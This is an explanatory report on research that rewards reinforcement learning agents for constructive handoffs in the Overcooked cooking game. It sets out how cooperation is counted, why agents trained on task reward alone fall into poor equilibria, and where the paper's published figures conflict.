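# Rewarding AI agents for teamwork during training, and what it does to task performance

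## What is a teaming bonus, and why might task reward not be enough?

A teaming bonus is an extra reward that an AI agent receives, only during training, when one agent builds on something a teammate did. Researchers add it to the task reward, which is the reward for the job itself. The idea comes from work on agents that have to cooperate with people or with unfamiliar software, where a team can score well even when its members hardly help each other. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested such a bonus in a cooking game called Overcooked and reported more cooperation at about the same score.

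### Learning from a shared reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its world, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, usually by giving every available action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for a little less than early ones. The agent has to try an action to learn what it is worth, so its early choices are close to random, and even a fairly good agent must sometimes try something other than what has worked best so far. This is called exploration, and much of the difficulty with teamwork starts with it.

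Two agents can share one reward, so that both receive the same number whichever of them earned it. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call this a common-payoff game in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Sharing removes any conflict of interest between the agents, but the reward doesn't reflect how much each one contributed, so an agent that stands idle while its partner does all the work receives the same reward.

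The simplest way to train such a pair is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play produced very strong players of Go and StarCraft. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why that success does not carry over to cooperation. When an opponent plays worse than expected, the agent benefits. In their small example, it plans for a payoff of 3 and gets 7. But when a partner plays differently than expected, the agent can do much worse than it planned. In the cooperative version of the example, it counts on the partner's best move, which would bring 8, and gets 1.

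Copies of one agent also settle on arbitrary habits. Robots that meet in a corridor might learn in self-play to swerve left or to swerve right. Either habit works within one training run, but robots from separate runs would crash half the time, as *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points out. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) posed the general problem of zero-shot coordination, which means building agents that can coordinate with new partners without practicing together first.

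### Overcooked and two of its kitchens

Carroll and colleagues built what became the usual test for this problem, a simplified version of a commercial video game. Two cooks move around a small grid. To make and deliver a soup, they have to put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with the tile in front to pick up or put down an object, for example. A cook or a section of counter can hold only one object at a time. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, and researchers still report results on them, as in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026).

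In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter cuts the kitchen in two. One cook can reach the onions and dishes and the other can reach the pots and serving area, so they must pass objects across the counter to deliver any soup. Counter Circuit is a ring-shaped corridor around a long central counter, with the onions on one side and the pots on the other. Either cook can walk around the counter and make soup alone, but passing onions over it saves the walk.

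Forced Coordination is a cooperation-required layout, since no cook can finish the task alone, while Counter Circuit is cooperation-optional because one cook can. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) studied this distinction in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* and showed that determining whether a problem needs more than one agent is computationally intractable in general. For a kitchen of this size, looking at the map is enough.

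### What the score leaves out

Biswas and colleagues tested agents trained by the four methods that recur in this literature. Each method builds a population of practice partners and trains an agent to work with them.

- FCP (Fictitious Co-Play), from Strouse and colleagues, trains 32 agents in self-play from different random starting points, keeps an untrained, a half-trained and a finished copy of each, and trains a new agent with partners from that frozen pool.
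- MEP (Maximum Entropy Population-based training), from Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, pays the partners for behaving in varied ways, and then has the new agent practise most with the partners it does worst with.
- HSP (Hidden-Utility Self-Play), from Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, gives the partners private likes and dislikes, such as a taste for tomatoes over onions, and trains an agent to work with them.
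- COLE (Cooperative Open-ended Learning), which *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes, works in generations, each time training a new strategy against a mixture of the partners with which cooperation currently goes badly.

The variety in these methods comes from the partners. The final agent learns mainly from task reward, and researchers usually judge it by task reward too.

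When a kitchen doesn't require cooperation, the score can hide large differences in how much teams cooperate. Biswas and colleagues counted what they call constructive interdependencies, which are roughly cases where one cook puts an object down, the other picks it up, and the object ends up in a finished soup without going back and forth. They had agents play with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit, a kitchen of this kind. COLE and HSP teams both scored 120 points, or six soups, but the COLE teams averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and the HSP teams 1.82.

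Teams of agents and human participants showed a similar pattern. In Forced Coordination the score and the count rose together, with a correlation of 0.81, while in Counter Circuit the correlation was only 0.19. The Counter Circuit result is more informative, because every soup in Forced Coordination needs three onions and a dish from the far side of the counter, so the count almost had to rise with the score.

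### The bonus formula

The remedy that Biswas and colleagues propose is to pay for the cooperation directly:

modified reward = task reward + α × teaming reward

The teaming reward measures constructive interdependencies, and the bonus weight α sets how much they count relative to the reward for soup. Biswas and colleagues used α = 0.3. On the simplest reading, each constructive interdependence scores 1, so a soup whose three onions were all passed across the counter would earn 20 points plus a bonus of 0.9.

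Adding reward terms to guide learning is an old practice called reward shaping, and researchers had already used it to train Overcooked agents. Carroll and colleagues gave their self-play agents small rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking, and lifting a soup out with a dish. They gradually reduced these rewards to zero during training. A single cook could earn all of them, whereas the teaming bonus takes two cooks to earn.

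MEP also adds a weighted bonus during training, and Zhao and colleagues also write its weight as α. But that bonus rewards the partner population for variety, so a partner can earn it by tossing an onion somewhere useless.

### Why a better joint strategy can stay undiscovered

Agents that train on task reward alone can fail to learn to pass onions, even though passing saves a lot of walking. Biswas and colleagues attribute this failure to the shadowed equilibrium problem. An equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A game can have several equilibria, some much better than others, and a pair of learners can get stuck in a poor one.

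Fulda and Ventura (2007), in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, traced the trouble to the way agents keep their accounts. They studied Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward for each action. The reward depends on what both agents do, but each agent keeps estimates only for its own actions. Its estimate for an action is therefore an average over whatever the partner happened to do:

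value of an action = sum over the partner's actions of (probability of the partner's action × shared reward for the pair)

An action that belongs to the best possible pair of actions can have a very low average reward, because the average includes every failed attempt. Fulda and Ventura call this action shadowing.

*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) illustrates the problem with the climbing game, a standard game in which two agents each choose one of three actions. If both choose a, they receive 11, the best possible result. If one chooses a and the other b, both lose 30. Action c never leads to a loss, but if both choose it, they get only 5. Against a partner who picks at random, a is worth −6.33 on average, b is worth −5.67 and c is worth 1.67. So an agent whose partner is exploring learns to choose c.

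The same thing can happen in a kitchen. One cook is near the onions and can either pass them over the counter or carry them to the pot alone. The other cook can either wait at the counter to receive them or work alone. The payoffs in this table are invented, and each one goes to both cooks.

| | Partner receives | Partner works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cook passes | 10 | 0 |
| Cook works alone | 6 | 8 |

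The best outcome, with a payoff of 10, is for one cook to pass an onion and the partner to receive it. If the partner ignores the onion, it stays on the counter and the payoff is 0. If one cook works alone while the partner waits, half the team is idle and the payoff is 6. If both cooks work alone, the payoff is 8. The outcomes with payoffs of 10 and 8 are both equilibria, because a cook who switches alone from either one lowers the payoff.

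Suppose that the partner receives with probability p. Then:

- passing is worth 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p
- working alone is worth 6p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 2p

Passing is better when 10p > 8 − 2p, which means the partner has to receive more than two thirds of the time (p > 2/3). A partner who is still choosing at random receives half the time, so passing earns 5 on average and working alone earns 7.

The problem can then get worse, because as the cook passes less, a waiting partner has less reason to wait and starts working alone too. Once p has fallen to 0.1, passing is worth 1 and working alone is worth 7.8. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) describes the same effect in a similar game, where trying the better pair of actions looks even worse after two agents have learned the safe pair than it did during random exploration.

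Adding a bonus b for each completed pass makes passing worth (10 + b)p, which beats working alone when b > 8/p − 12. If the partner receives half the time, any bonus above 4 is enough. If it receives a quarter of the time, the bonus must exceed 20, twice what the pass itself is worth. The bonus needed is therefore smallest early in training, before the partner has stopped waiting for passes. Since b is the teaming reward multiplied by α, a bonus above 4 with α = 0.3 requires a teaming reward above 13.3 per completed pass. In this example, the bonus makes passing worthwhile before the partner receives reliably, but doesn't change which outcome is best, since 10 already beats 8.

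The calculation assumes the partner's habits are fixed, but they change during training. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes the general point that treating other agents as part of the environment is exact when their behavior is fixed and fails when they are also learning. Here the partner's own incentives help. If the cook passes with probability q, receiving is worth 6 + 4q to the partner and working alone is worth 8 − 8q, so receiving is better when q exceeds 1/6. Two agents that start by choosing between their two actions with equal probability and learn at the same speed would probably escape the trap, because the partner's chance of receiving rises faster than the cook's chance of passing falls.

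Cooperation is harder to learn in a real kitchen than when each cook chooses by coin toss. A random agent rarely picks up an onion, carries it to the central counter and sets it down, and a random partner rarely collects it and then finds the pot. With both probabilities near zero, each cook does better alone. In the climbing game, even starting with random choices does not help, since both agents lean towards c. This is also why Matignon and colleagues can give a stricter definition than Fulda and Ventura, under which an equilibrium is shadowed when one agent's departure from it can bring a lower payoff than any single departure from the rival equilibrium. A game with two actions each, like the kitchen payoff table above, cannot meet that definition because both equilibria share the same two failures, though it does fit action shadowing.

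The problem persists with more powerful learning methods. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested deep reinforcement learning methods on the climbing game, running each method 50 times. Methods with a centralized critic, a component that sees both agents' actions during training, also drifted to the inferior action.

Another remedy is to change the learning algorithm instead of adding a bonus. Fulda and Ventura generally prefer changing the algorithm to changing the rewards, because a learner that copes with shadowing will do so whatever the rewards are. Lauer and Riedmiller proposed one such algorithm in 2000, an optimistic learner that records only the best reward each action has ever produced. In the kitchen example, it would record 10 for passing and 8 for working alone, so it would pass. Matignon and colleagues confirm that it finds the best joint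 action in the climbing game when rewards are deterministic. When rewards are noisy, it overvalues actions that once produced a high reward by chance.

It is less clear that shadowing explains what happens in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues offer it as the reason but do not test it separately. The explanation only holds if passing scores higher than working alone. Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) say in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* that carrying onions alone gets a moderate score with any partner but never a top one, while passing is faster but riskier. Yet the COLE and HSP teams both scored 120, even though they cooperated by very different amounts. If that is typical, agents that work alone lose few or no points, and the case for a bonus depends on what happens when they meet a partner who does pass.

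Biswas and colleagues also tested the agents with a scripted partner who kept putting onions on the central counter. The FCP and HSP agents accepted none of these offers and their teams scored 0, although HSP had scored 120 points in self-play in the same kitchen. MEP agents ignored about 76% of the offers and their teams averaged 43 points, while COLE agents ignored about 89% and their teams averaged 36. So task reward can expose an agent that does not cooperate if someone tests it with a partner who depends on cooperation.

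## How is cooperation turned into a number that can be rewarded?

To reward agents for cooperating, a training program has to identify cooperation from a record of the game that contains only positions, objects and moves. Some older measures of teamwork use the time each member stands idle or the share of the jobs each one does. These measure individual effort, and two cooks can each do half the jobs without using anything the other produced. Biswas and colleagues instead count only the times one cook's action creates a condition that the other cook's later action needs.

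### From game states to facts

The notation comes from STRIPS, a formalism for automated planning that Fikes and Nilsson introduced in 1971. STRIPS describes a state of the world by listing the facts that are true in it. In a kitchen, these might be that the counter is empty, that the soup in the pot is ready, or that someone has served a soup. An action a consists of three sets of facts:

- pre(a), the preconditions, which must be true before an agent can take the action
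- add(a), the facts that become true when an agent takes it
- del(a), the facts that stop being true

Overcooked does not produce such lists by itself. A designer has to choose the vocabulary of facts, write a function that converts each game state into the set of facts true in it, and describe the preconditions and effects of every action. Biswas and colleagues supply software that then does the counting, which can include only what the vocabulary covers. They designed the software to work for other games once someone rewrites the conversion function.

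### One onion, from counter to served soup

An interdependence is a pair of actions by two different agents. The giver acts at time t₀, the receiver acts k steps later, and the pair qualifies if

add(giver's action at t₀) ⊆ pre(receiver's action at t₀ + k)

In an interdependence, the giver's action makes something true that the receiver's action needs. Each interdependence also has an object, such as the onion that changes hands. Biswas and colleagues call a move a trigger action if a teammate could build on it, whether or not the teammate does. The scripted cook who kept putting onions on the counter took many trigger actions, but only the few onions that a partner picked up produced interdependencies.

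The table shows one onion's path through Counter Circuit. The time steps are invented. The other two onions for the soup go into the pot by step 35.

| Step | Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cook A puts the onion on the counter | A holds the onion; counter is empty | Onion is on the counter | A holds the onion; counter is empty |
| 16 | Cook B picks it up | Onion is on the counter | B holds the onion; counter is empty | Onion is on the counter |
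| 21 | B puts it in the pot | B holds the onion | Onion is in the pot | B holds the onion |
| 60 | B fills a dish with the soup | Soup is ready; B holds a dish | Onion is in B's dish | Onion is in the pot |
| 66 | B serves the soup | Onion is in B's dish | Onion is in a served soup | Onion is in B's dish |

The actions at steps 10 and 16 form an interdependence, because A puts the onion on the counter and B needs it there to pick it up. After step 16, B relies only on its own earlier actions and on the pot.

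The table leaves out that A's hands become free when A puts the onion down. If the designer includes this effect, the formula no longer counts the handoff, because B can pick up the onion whether or not A's hands are free. The published pseudocode uses a looser test, which requires only one of the giver's effects to match one of the receiver's preconditions. That test counts the handoff, but it could also count less obvious pairs. For example, B empties the counter by taking the onion, and A needs an empty counter to put down the next one.

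### Which interdependencies are constructive

Biswas and colleagues count an interdependence as constructive only if it is both goal-reaching and non-looping, because cooks can exchange objects repeatedly without making soup.

An interdependence is goal-reaching if its object's state at the end of the round is one of the goal facts. Checking this means following the object through every later change that involves it. In the table, the onion moves from the counter to B's hands, the pot, the dish and the serving area, and it ends up in a served soup, which is the goal.

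An interdependence is non-looping if it satisfies a rule for each agent:

- Giver rule: the giver never gets the object back later in the same state.
- Receiver rule: the receiver never had the object earlier in that state.

The handoff in the table passes all of these tests. But if the round ended at step 65, with B standing at the serving area, the onion would be in a dish that had not been served. The handoff would then not be goal-reaching, even though both cooks had done the same things as before.

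In a loop, B picks up the onion and puts it back on the counter, and A then takes it to the pot and later serves the soup. The onion reaches the goal, but B contributes nothing, so neither handoff counts. The one from A to B breaks the giver rule because A gets the onion back unchanged, and the one from B to A breaks the receiver rule because A had the onion before.

The two rules can also be too strict. If A then passes the onion to B again and B cooks it, A has saved B a walk. But none of the onion's three trips across the counter counts, because B had already held the onion before the last one.

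The phrase "in the same state" allows back-and-forth work to count. If A hands B an onion, and B cooks it and passes the soup back for A to serve, both handoffs can count because A receives something different from what A gave.

### The detection algorithm

The program that does the counting goes through the record of a round twice:

1. It goes through the whole round and records every object that a cook delivered.
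2. It returns to the start and keeps a list, for each cook, of the effects of that cook's actions. At every time step it drops the effects that no longer hold, such as an onion's place on a counter after someone has moved it.
3. It compares the preconditions of each cook's current action with the other cook's list.
4. When it finds a match, it checks whether the object is among the delivered ones, whether the giver gets it back in the same state, and whether the receiver already had it in that state.
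5. It adds the match to a tally. A match that passes every check is constructive, one that breaks the giver or receiver rule is looping, and one whose object never reached the goal is irrelevant.

The pseudocode has a fourth tally for other non-constructive interdependencies, but as printed it would always stay at zero, because a match that fails must either loop or miss the goal. Biswas and colleagues report all failed matches as a single non-constructive figure.

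Forced Coordination can be used to check the detector, because four objects must cross the counter for every soup, so the detector should count at least four constructive interdependencies per soup. In the rounds that people played with the four kinds of agent, the published averages work out to between 3.9 and 4.0. The self-play figures fit less well. COLE teams averaged 200 points, or ten soups, but only 30.43 constructive interdependencies instead of at least 40. Either the detector missed some handoffs or the two averages cover different rounds.

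### A loop that helps

Biswas and colleagues also describe how the count would work in a search-and-rescue game. A house is partly on fire, with victims in several rooms. Firefighters can clear debris, put out fires and carry equipment, and only nurses can treat victims. At the end, every agent receives 10 points for each victim treated. If a firefighter near a medical kit brings it to a nurse, who uses it on a victim, the handoff counts as constructive, just as passing an onion does.

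A harder case involves a nurse who needs free hands. The nurse gives the medical kit to a police officer, starts treating a victim bare-handed, then takes the kit back and uses it to finish the treatment. The officer helped by holding the kit, but the nurse got it back in the same state, so under the giver rule the handoff is a loop and doesn't count.

Biswas and colleagues propose giving the kit a more detailed state, which labels it as unused, used for treatment, or passed temporarily. The kit that comes back then has a different label from the one the nurse handed over, so the handoff no longer breaks the rule.

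This works only if the labels are accurate. The right label depends on why the nurse handed over the kit. Biswas and colleagues would set it from the context, such as whether the transfer was part of treating a victim, but someone has to turn that into a rule for each game. A rule that labelled every transfer as temporary would also let through a pointless exchange, as long as a nurse eventually used the kit.

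Their example of a firefighter who puts out a fire fits the definitions even less well. A nurse needs 20 time steps to treat a victim, or 100 if the room is burning, so the firefighter saves up to 80 steps. But the nurse can treat the victim either way, so putting out the fire satisfies a precondition only if the designer defines fast treatment as a separate action. The fire is the object in this interdependence, and it does not become part of a treated victim the way an onion becomes part of a soup. The interdependence is therefore goal-reaching only if the designer lists the extinguished fire as a goal.

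### When to pay the bonus

All of these checks are simple once a round is over, but timing is a problem during training. When B picks up the onion at step 16, no program can tell whether the onion will end up in a served soup. That becomes clear at step 66. The giver rule can take even longer to check because it covers the rest of the round.

Biswas and colleagues give the formula, the bonus weight and the length of training (5 million time steps). They do not state when in a round the agents receive the bonus, or whether both cooks receive it. At least three arrangements are possible, and they would teach the agents differently.

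One option is to give the bonus at delivery, so that only handoffs that reached the goal earn it. But the bonus then arrives 50 steps after the pick-up. If each step of delay takes 1% off the value of a reward, as is common, a bonus of 0.3 given at step 66 is worth about 0.18 at step 16. The learner also has to work out which of the many moves in between earned the bonus. An agent that sees only the current state of the kitchen cannot predict which soup will bring a bonus, because two pots can look identical even if the cooks passed the onions for one and carried them for the other.

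Another option is to wait until the round is over and then record the bonus at the step where the handoff took place. This is practical when rounds are short, because many reinforcement learning methods collect a batch of experience before they update the policy. It removes most of the delay between the handoff and its reward. The agent still cannot foresee at step 16 whether a given handoff will lead to a bonus, but over many rounds it can learn how often such handoffs do.

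The simplest option is to reward every pick-up as soon as it happens. This rewards interdependence whether or not it is constructive, so agents could earn rewards for picking up onions that never reach a pot.

Who receives the bonus matters too. If only the cook who receives the onions gets it, the giver's sole reason to put them on the counter is the shared reward for soup, which had already failed to teach passing. Since the cooks share the task reward, the bonus is most likely shared too. But another team that used α = 0.3 and different timing would not be repeating the same experiment.

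### What the count leaves out

Teamwork researchers distinguish four kinds of interdependence, which Singh, Miller and Sonenberg adapted for software agents. Biswas and colleagues aimed to measure only the sequential and reciprocal kinds.

| Kind | How the members depend on each other | Example | In the count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | They work separately and their results add up | Each cook makes soups alone | No |
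| Sequential | One member's output is another's input | A passes onions to B | Yes |
| Reciprocal | Work passes in both directions | A passes onions and B passes the soup back | Yes, as separate handoffs |
| Team | They work at the same time, sometimes in a joint action | Two agents lift an item together | No |

Leaving out pooled work is a deliberate choice, and others make it too. *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) treats dividing the work without helping as an alternative to cooperation for agents with a shared reward. But when pooled work is left out, two cooks who agree to use one pot each and never get in each other's way score zero, even though a sensible division of labour is often what people mean by good teamwork.

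Some divisions of labour are harder to classify. Suppose one cook fills the pots and the other serves the soups. The server clearly depends on the cook who filled the pot. But the server can fill a dish only when a soup is ready, and on a strict reading no cook's action adds the fact "soup is ready", because the pot finishes the soup 20 steps after the last onion goes in. Whether this teamwork counts depends on how the designer wrote the facts.

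The measure also leaves out help that consists of being in the right place. For example, a cook who steps aside in a narrow corridor lets the other one through. The designer could include a fact for each free tile, so that stepping aside satisfies a precondition of the partner's move, but the interdependence still could not be constructive because a tile never becomes part of a soup. Molinghen and colleagues study a game built around this kind of help, in which agents have to cross a grid of coloured laser beams to reach exits. An agent can safely stand in a beam of its own colour and block it, which lets teammates pass without any object changing hands. Molinghen and colleagues record this help in a graph, with an arrow from the helper to the agent that benefits, marked with the time.

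The count also doesn't measure how useful a handoff was. If the partner is on the far side of the kitchen and has to come back for the onion, a handoff may save no time or even waste some, yet it counts as much as one that spares a cook a long walk. Measuring the time saved would require comparing the round with what would have happened without the handoff, but the algorithm uses only what did happen.

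The count is a raw total, so it also rises with the amount of soup. A team that passes every onion for three soups gets nine from its onions, while a team that passes half the onions for eight soups gets twelve. *Teams without teams* (2026), which measures collaboration from records of who built on whose work, instead uses the proportion of all actions that build on another member's contribution. It measures reciprocity separately, as the share of linked pairs in which each member has built on the other's work. With two cooks, that share can only be 0 or 1, and it would be 0 if A supplied all the onions and B did everything else, however many onions A passed. However, a team could raise a bonus based on a proportion by doing less work alone.

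Molinghen and colleagues point out that a low count, even an accurate one, may mean either that the team failed to cooperate or that the task didn't call for cooperation. To tell which, one has to know whether the task requires cooperation. When there are too many maps to inspect one by one, Molinghen and colleagues translate the rules of the laser game into a logical formula and have a solver search for a way to win without help within a set number of moves. A layout requires cooperation if it can be won, but not without help within that number of moves.

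The researchers then trained agents on layouts that had passed this test. On new layouts of the same kind, agents reached their own exits at most 29% of the time on average, but the whole team succeeded in at most 0.4% of attempts. The agents earned a reward for each exit, so they could earn some reward without giving the help the full task required. Forced Coordination avoids this problem because the cooks score only for a delivered soup.

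## Do agents cooperate more when the bonus is added, and does the task suffer?

When Biswas and colleagues added the bonus to three training methods, the agents' teaming reward rose throughout training and their task reward stayed about the same. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and describe it only briefly. Most of their results come from agents trained on task reward alone, which serve as the baseline for judging the bonus.

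### How much agents cooperate without a bonus

The baseline covers COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP agents in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, the agents' partners were a scripted cook, copies of themselves, computer models of human players, and real people. In Forced Coordination, where cooperation is required, they had the same partners except the scripted cook. The human models came from ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues' toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners.

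The tables give the published averages, with points first and constructive interdependencies second. A delivered soup is worth 20 points.

| Counter Circuit | Scripted cook | Self-play | Human model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 36 / 0.60 | 120 / 10.23 | 100 / 7.52 | 76.21 / 1.89 |
| MEP | 43.33 / 0.83 | 100 / 1.05 | 140 / 1.05 | 50 / 0.92 |
| HSP | 0 / 0 | 120 / 1.82 | 160 / 4.5 | 41.11 / 1.38 |
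| FCP | 0 / 0 | 60 / 0 | 100 / 6.02 | 22.55 / 0.97 |

| Forced Coordination | Self-play | Human model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 200 / 30.43 | 200 / 35 | 56.87 / 11.37 |
| MEP | 140 / 29.5 | 180 / 29.5 | 44.1 / 8.69 |
| HSP | 100 / 22.87 | 180 / 30 | 60.55 / 12.05 |
| FCP | 80 / 16 | 120 / 24 | 35.34 / 7.06 |

### The scripted cook

The scripted cook keeps putting onions on the central counter, which is one half of a plan that Carroll and colleagues described for Counter Circuit. The agent's half is to pick up the onions, put them in the pot and later serve the soup. COLE agents managed 0.60 constructive interdependencies per round, against 4.425 if both cooks had followed the plan. MEP agents managed 0.83 against 6.59. The four kinds of agent failed to respond to between 76% and 100% of the scripted cook's attempts.

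The ceilings of 4.425 for COLE and 6.59 for MEP are hard to interpret. If both cooks follow the plan, the ceiling shouldn't depend on which agent they replaced, yet it differs between COLE and MEP and is zero for HSP and FCP. Biswas and colleagues may have scaled each ceiling to the number of soups the team actually delivered. MEP teams averaged 2.17 soups, which take about 6.5 onions, and HSP and FCP teams delivered none. The fit is looser for COLE, whose 1.8 soups would take 5.4 onions. If the ceilings were scaled this way, they understate what a cooperative agent could have achieved, because it would also have delivered more soup.

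The zero scores are also strange. A cook can make soup alone in Counter Circuit, so an agent that ignored the onions on the counter should still have scored something, as HSP agents did when paired with copies of themselves. The scripted cook may have blocked the route by staying near the onions, since the corridor is one tile wide and two cooks cannot pass each other. The share of unanswered attempts doesn't show whether an agent failed to recognise an offer or was stuck.

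These averages may also come from fewer than the 50 rounds that Biswas and colleagues report. An average of 43.33 points over 50 rounds would mean 108.3 soups in total, but teams can deliver only whole soups. Thirteen soups in six rounds would give exactly 43.33. MEP's 0.83 constructive interdependencies and FCP's 0.17 non-constructive ones also fit six rounds but not 50. COLE's averages fit either 50 rounds or five. If the averages come from five or six rounds each, the difference between COLE and MEP means little, although the complete failure of HSP and FCP is still notable.

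### Copies and human models

Only COLE teams cooperated much in Counter Circuit, even in self-play, where each agent's partner has exactly its own habits and coordination should be easiest. COLE teams had 1.7 constructive interdependencies per soup, so they may have passed more than half of their onions. MEP teams delivered five soups with about one constructive interdependence in total, and FCP teams delivered three soups with none.

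MEP and HSP teams did exchange objects in Counter Circuit, but mostly in ways that failed the test for constructive interdependence. MEP teams averaged 10.19 non-constructive interdependencies and HSP teams 12.32. Biswas and colleagues say that non-constructive interdependencies outnumber constructive ones in every self-play team in this kitchen. But in their own figures, COLE had more constructive interdependencies (10.23) than non-constructive ones (6.58), and FCP had none of either.

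With the human models, non-constructive interdependencies outnumbered constructive ones for all four kinds of agent. HSP had the highest score, 160, with 4.5 constructive interdependencies, while FCP scored 100 with 6.02. MEP had the least cooperation and the second-highest score, 140, although Biswas and colleagues describe its score as the highest.

HSP teams also scored much higher with the human models than with real people (160 points versus 41). This gap is a reason not to treat the models as substitutes for human players, though differences in round length could account for some of it.

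### People

For the user study, Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students aged 18 to 31, five of whom took part in a pilot. Nearly two thirds had never played Overcooked. Each participant played a practice round with a scripted agent, then 16 rounds with different trained partners, and filled in a short questionnaire after each round.

In Counter Circuit, teams of people and agents averaged between 0.92 and 1.89 constructive interdependencies per round. COLE teams had the highest count, but they also made the most soup. Per soup, FCP teams had the most at 0.86, followed by HSP teams at 0.67, COLE teams at 0.50 and MEP teams at 0.37. All are far below the three per soup that a team would reach by passing every onion across the counter.

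The participants did try to cooperate, but in Counter Circuit, COLE agents left 70% of these attempts unanswered, HSP agents 81%, MEP agents 82% and FCP agents 98%. In Forced Coordination, where no soup can be made without handoffs, the figures were still between 37% and 41%. Some attempts will always go unanswered, for instance when a player puts down more onions than the pot can take or the round ends too soon. The Forced Coordination figures therefore give a rough idea of how many attempts fail for such reasons, and the agents in Counter Circuit left about twice that share unanswered. Biswas and colleagues warn that failing to respond can erode people's trust in an agent.

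FCP teams averaged nearly one constructive interdependence per round, although FCP agents ignored almost everything their human partners offered. In most of those interdependencies, the person probably picked up something the agent had put down. The count includes interdependencies in both directions, so an unresponsive agent can get credit for its partner's flexibility.

The correlations between score and constructive interdependence, 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit, also come from these games with people. Score accounts for about 66% of the variation in constructive interdependence in Forced Coordination, but only about 4% in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that task reward indicates cooperation reasonably well where cooperation is required, but poorly where it is optional.

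Both correlations are hard to interpret. Since every soup in Forced Coordination needs four handoffs, the correlation there should be close to 1. Biswas and colleagues do not explain why it is lower, or whether each data point is a single round or an average. In Counter Circuit, most teams hardly cooperated. A quantity that barely varies cannot correlate strongly with anything, so the 0.19 does not show that more cooperation would have left the score unchanged.

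Results from the best teams suggest that cooperation may help. For each kind of agent, the highest-scoring team of a person and an agent in Counter Circuit had more constructive interdependencies than the average team. The best HSP team scored 80 points and had 3.5 interdependencies, while the average HSP team scored 41 and had 1.38. The best teams had more interdependencies partly because they made more soup, but they also had more per soup for every kind of agent except MEP. In a June 2025 version of the paper, Biswas and colleagues report that the COLE agent in the best team left 12% of its partner's attempts unanswered, compared with 70% for COLE agents in general. The HSP agent left 33% unanswered, compared with 81%. However, these are only a few teams, chosen for their high scores, and they may simply have included better players.

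### Conflicting figures

Some of the baseline figures conflict. MEP agents have 1.83 constructive interdependencies with the scripted cook in the published text but 0.83 in the accompanying table. Other figures changed between the June 2025 version and the published one, and Biswas and colleagues do not explain the changes.

| Result | June 2025 | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds with the scripted cook | 20 | 50 |
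| MEP with the scripted cook: constructive | 1.834 | 0.83 in the table, 1.83 in the text |
| Best COLE team with a person, Counter Circuit: constructive | 8.0 | 3.79 |
| Average COLE team with a person, Counter Circuit: non-constructive | 3.29 | 6.29 |
| Best MEP team with a person, Counter Circuit: non-constructive | 76.47 | 7.47 |
| Self-play and human-model results | Best team of each kind | Average for each kind |

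Some of these changes look like corrected typing errors, such as 76.47 becoming 7.47. Others are harder to explain. The number of rounds with the scripted cook rose from 20 to 50, but the average scores and the shares of unanswered attempts stayed exactly the same. The self-play and human-model figures also stayed the same, although their label changed. The self-play and human-model scores are all multiples of 20, as single-round scores would be, but counts such as 10.23 can only be averages.

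MEP has the same two counts in self-play and with the human models, 1.05 in Counter Circuit and 29.5 in Forced Coordination. At least one pair is probably a copying mistake. In Forced Coordination, 29.5 fits the self-play score better, since the seven soups delivered in self-play need at least 28 handoffs and the nine delivered with the human models need at least 36. But the COLE and HSP counts with the human models are also too low for their scores, so this doesn't settle which MEP pair is wrong.

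The description of the task also varies. In the main text, the team must deliver three soups within a time limit, but in the study instructions, each 60-second round is for a single soup. The best team of a person and an agent scored 120 points, which is six soups.

The main finding about the baseline holds whichever figures are correct. Agents trained on task reward alone cooperated little in Counter Circuit, except for COLE in self-play and, to a lesser extent, three of the four kinds of agent when paired with the human models. But small differences between the methods are not reliable, and the bonus experiment used the same measuring software, so small differences in its results may be unreliable too.

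### Training with the bonus

In the June 2025 version, Biswas and colleagues only suggested using the count as a reward in future work. They report the experiment in the March 2026 version, published in the AAAI conference proceedings.

They trained two versions of the FCP, MEP and HSP agents for 5 million time steps each. One version learned from the task reward alone, and the other also received the teaming reward, with α = 0.3. For each method, they compared how the two rewards changed during training. The software could still measure the teaming reward that the task-only agents would have earned.

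With the bonus, the teaming reward rose consistently throughout training for all three methods, while without it the reward stayed nearly flat. Biswas and colleagues describe task reward as "comparable" in the text and as unchanged in the caption to the training curves. They plot these results but do not quantify the rise in teaming reward or any difference in task reward.

The teaming reward rose, so the agents must have completed enough handoffs to learn from. This was not guaranteed, because an agent can learn from a bonus only if it sometimes earns it. Under the shadowed equilibrium explanation, agents fail to cooperate because they rarely encounter successful cooperation in training. The reward rose with all three methods, although they train with quite different partners.

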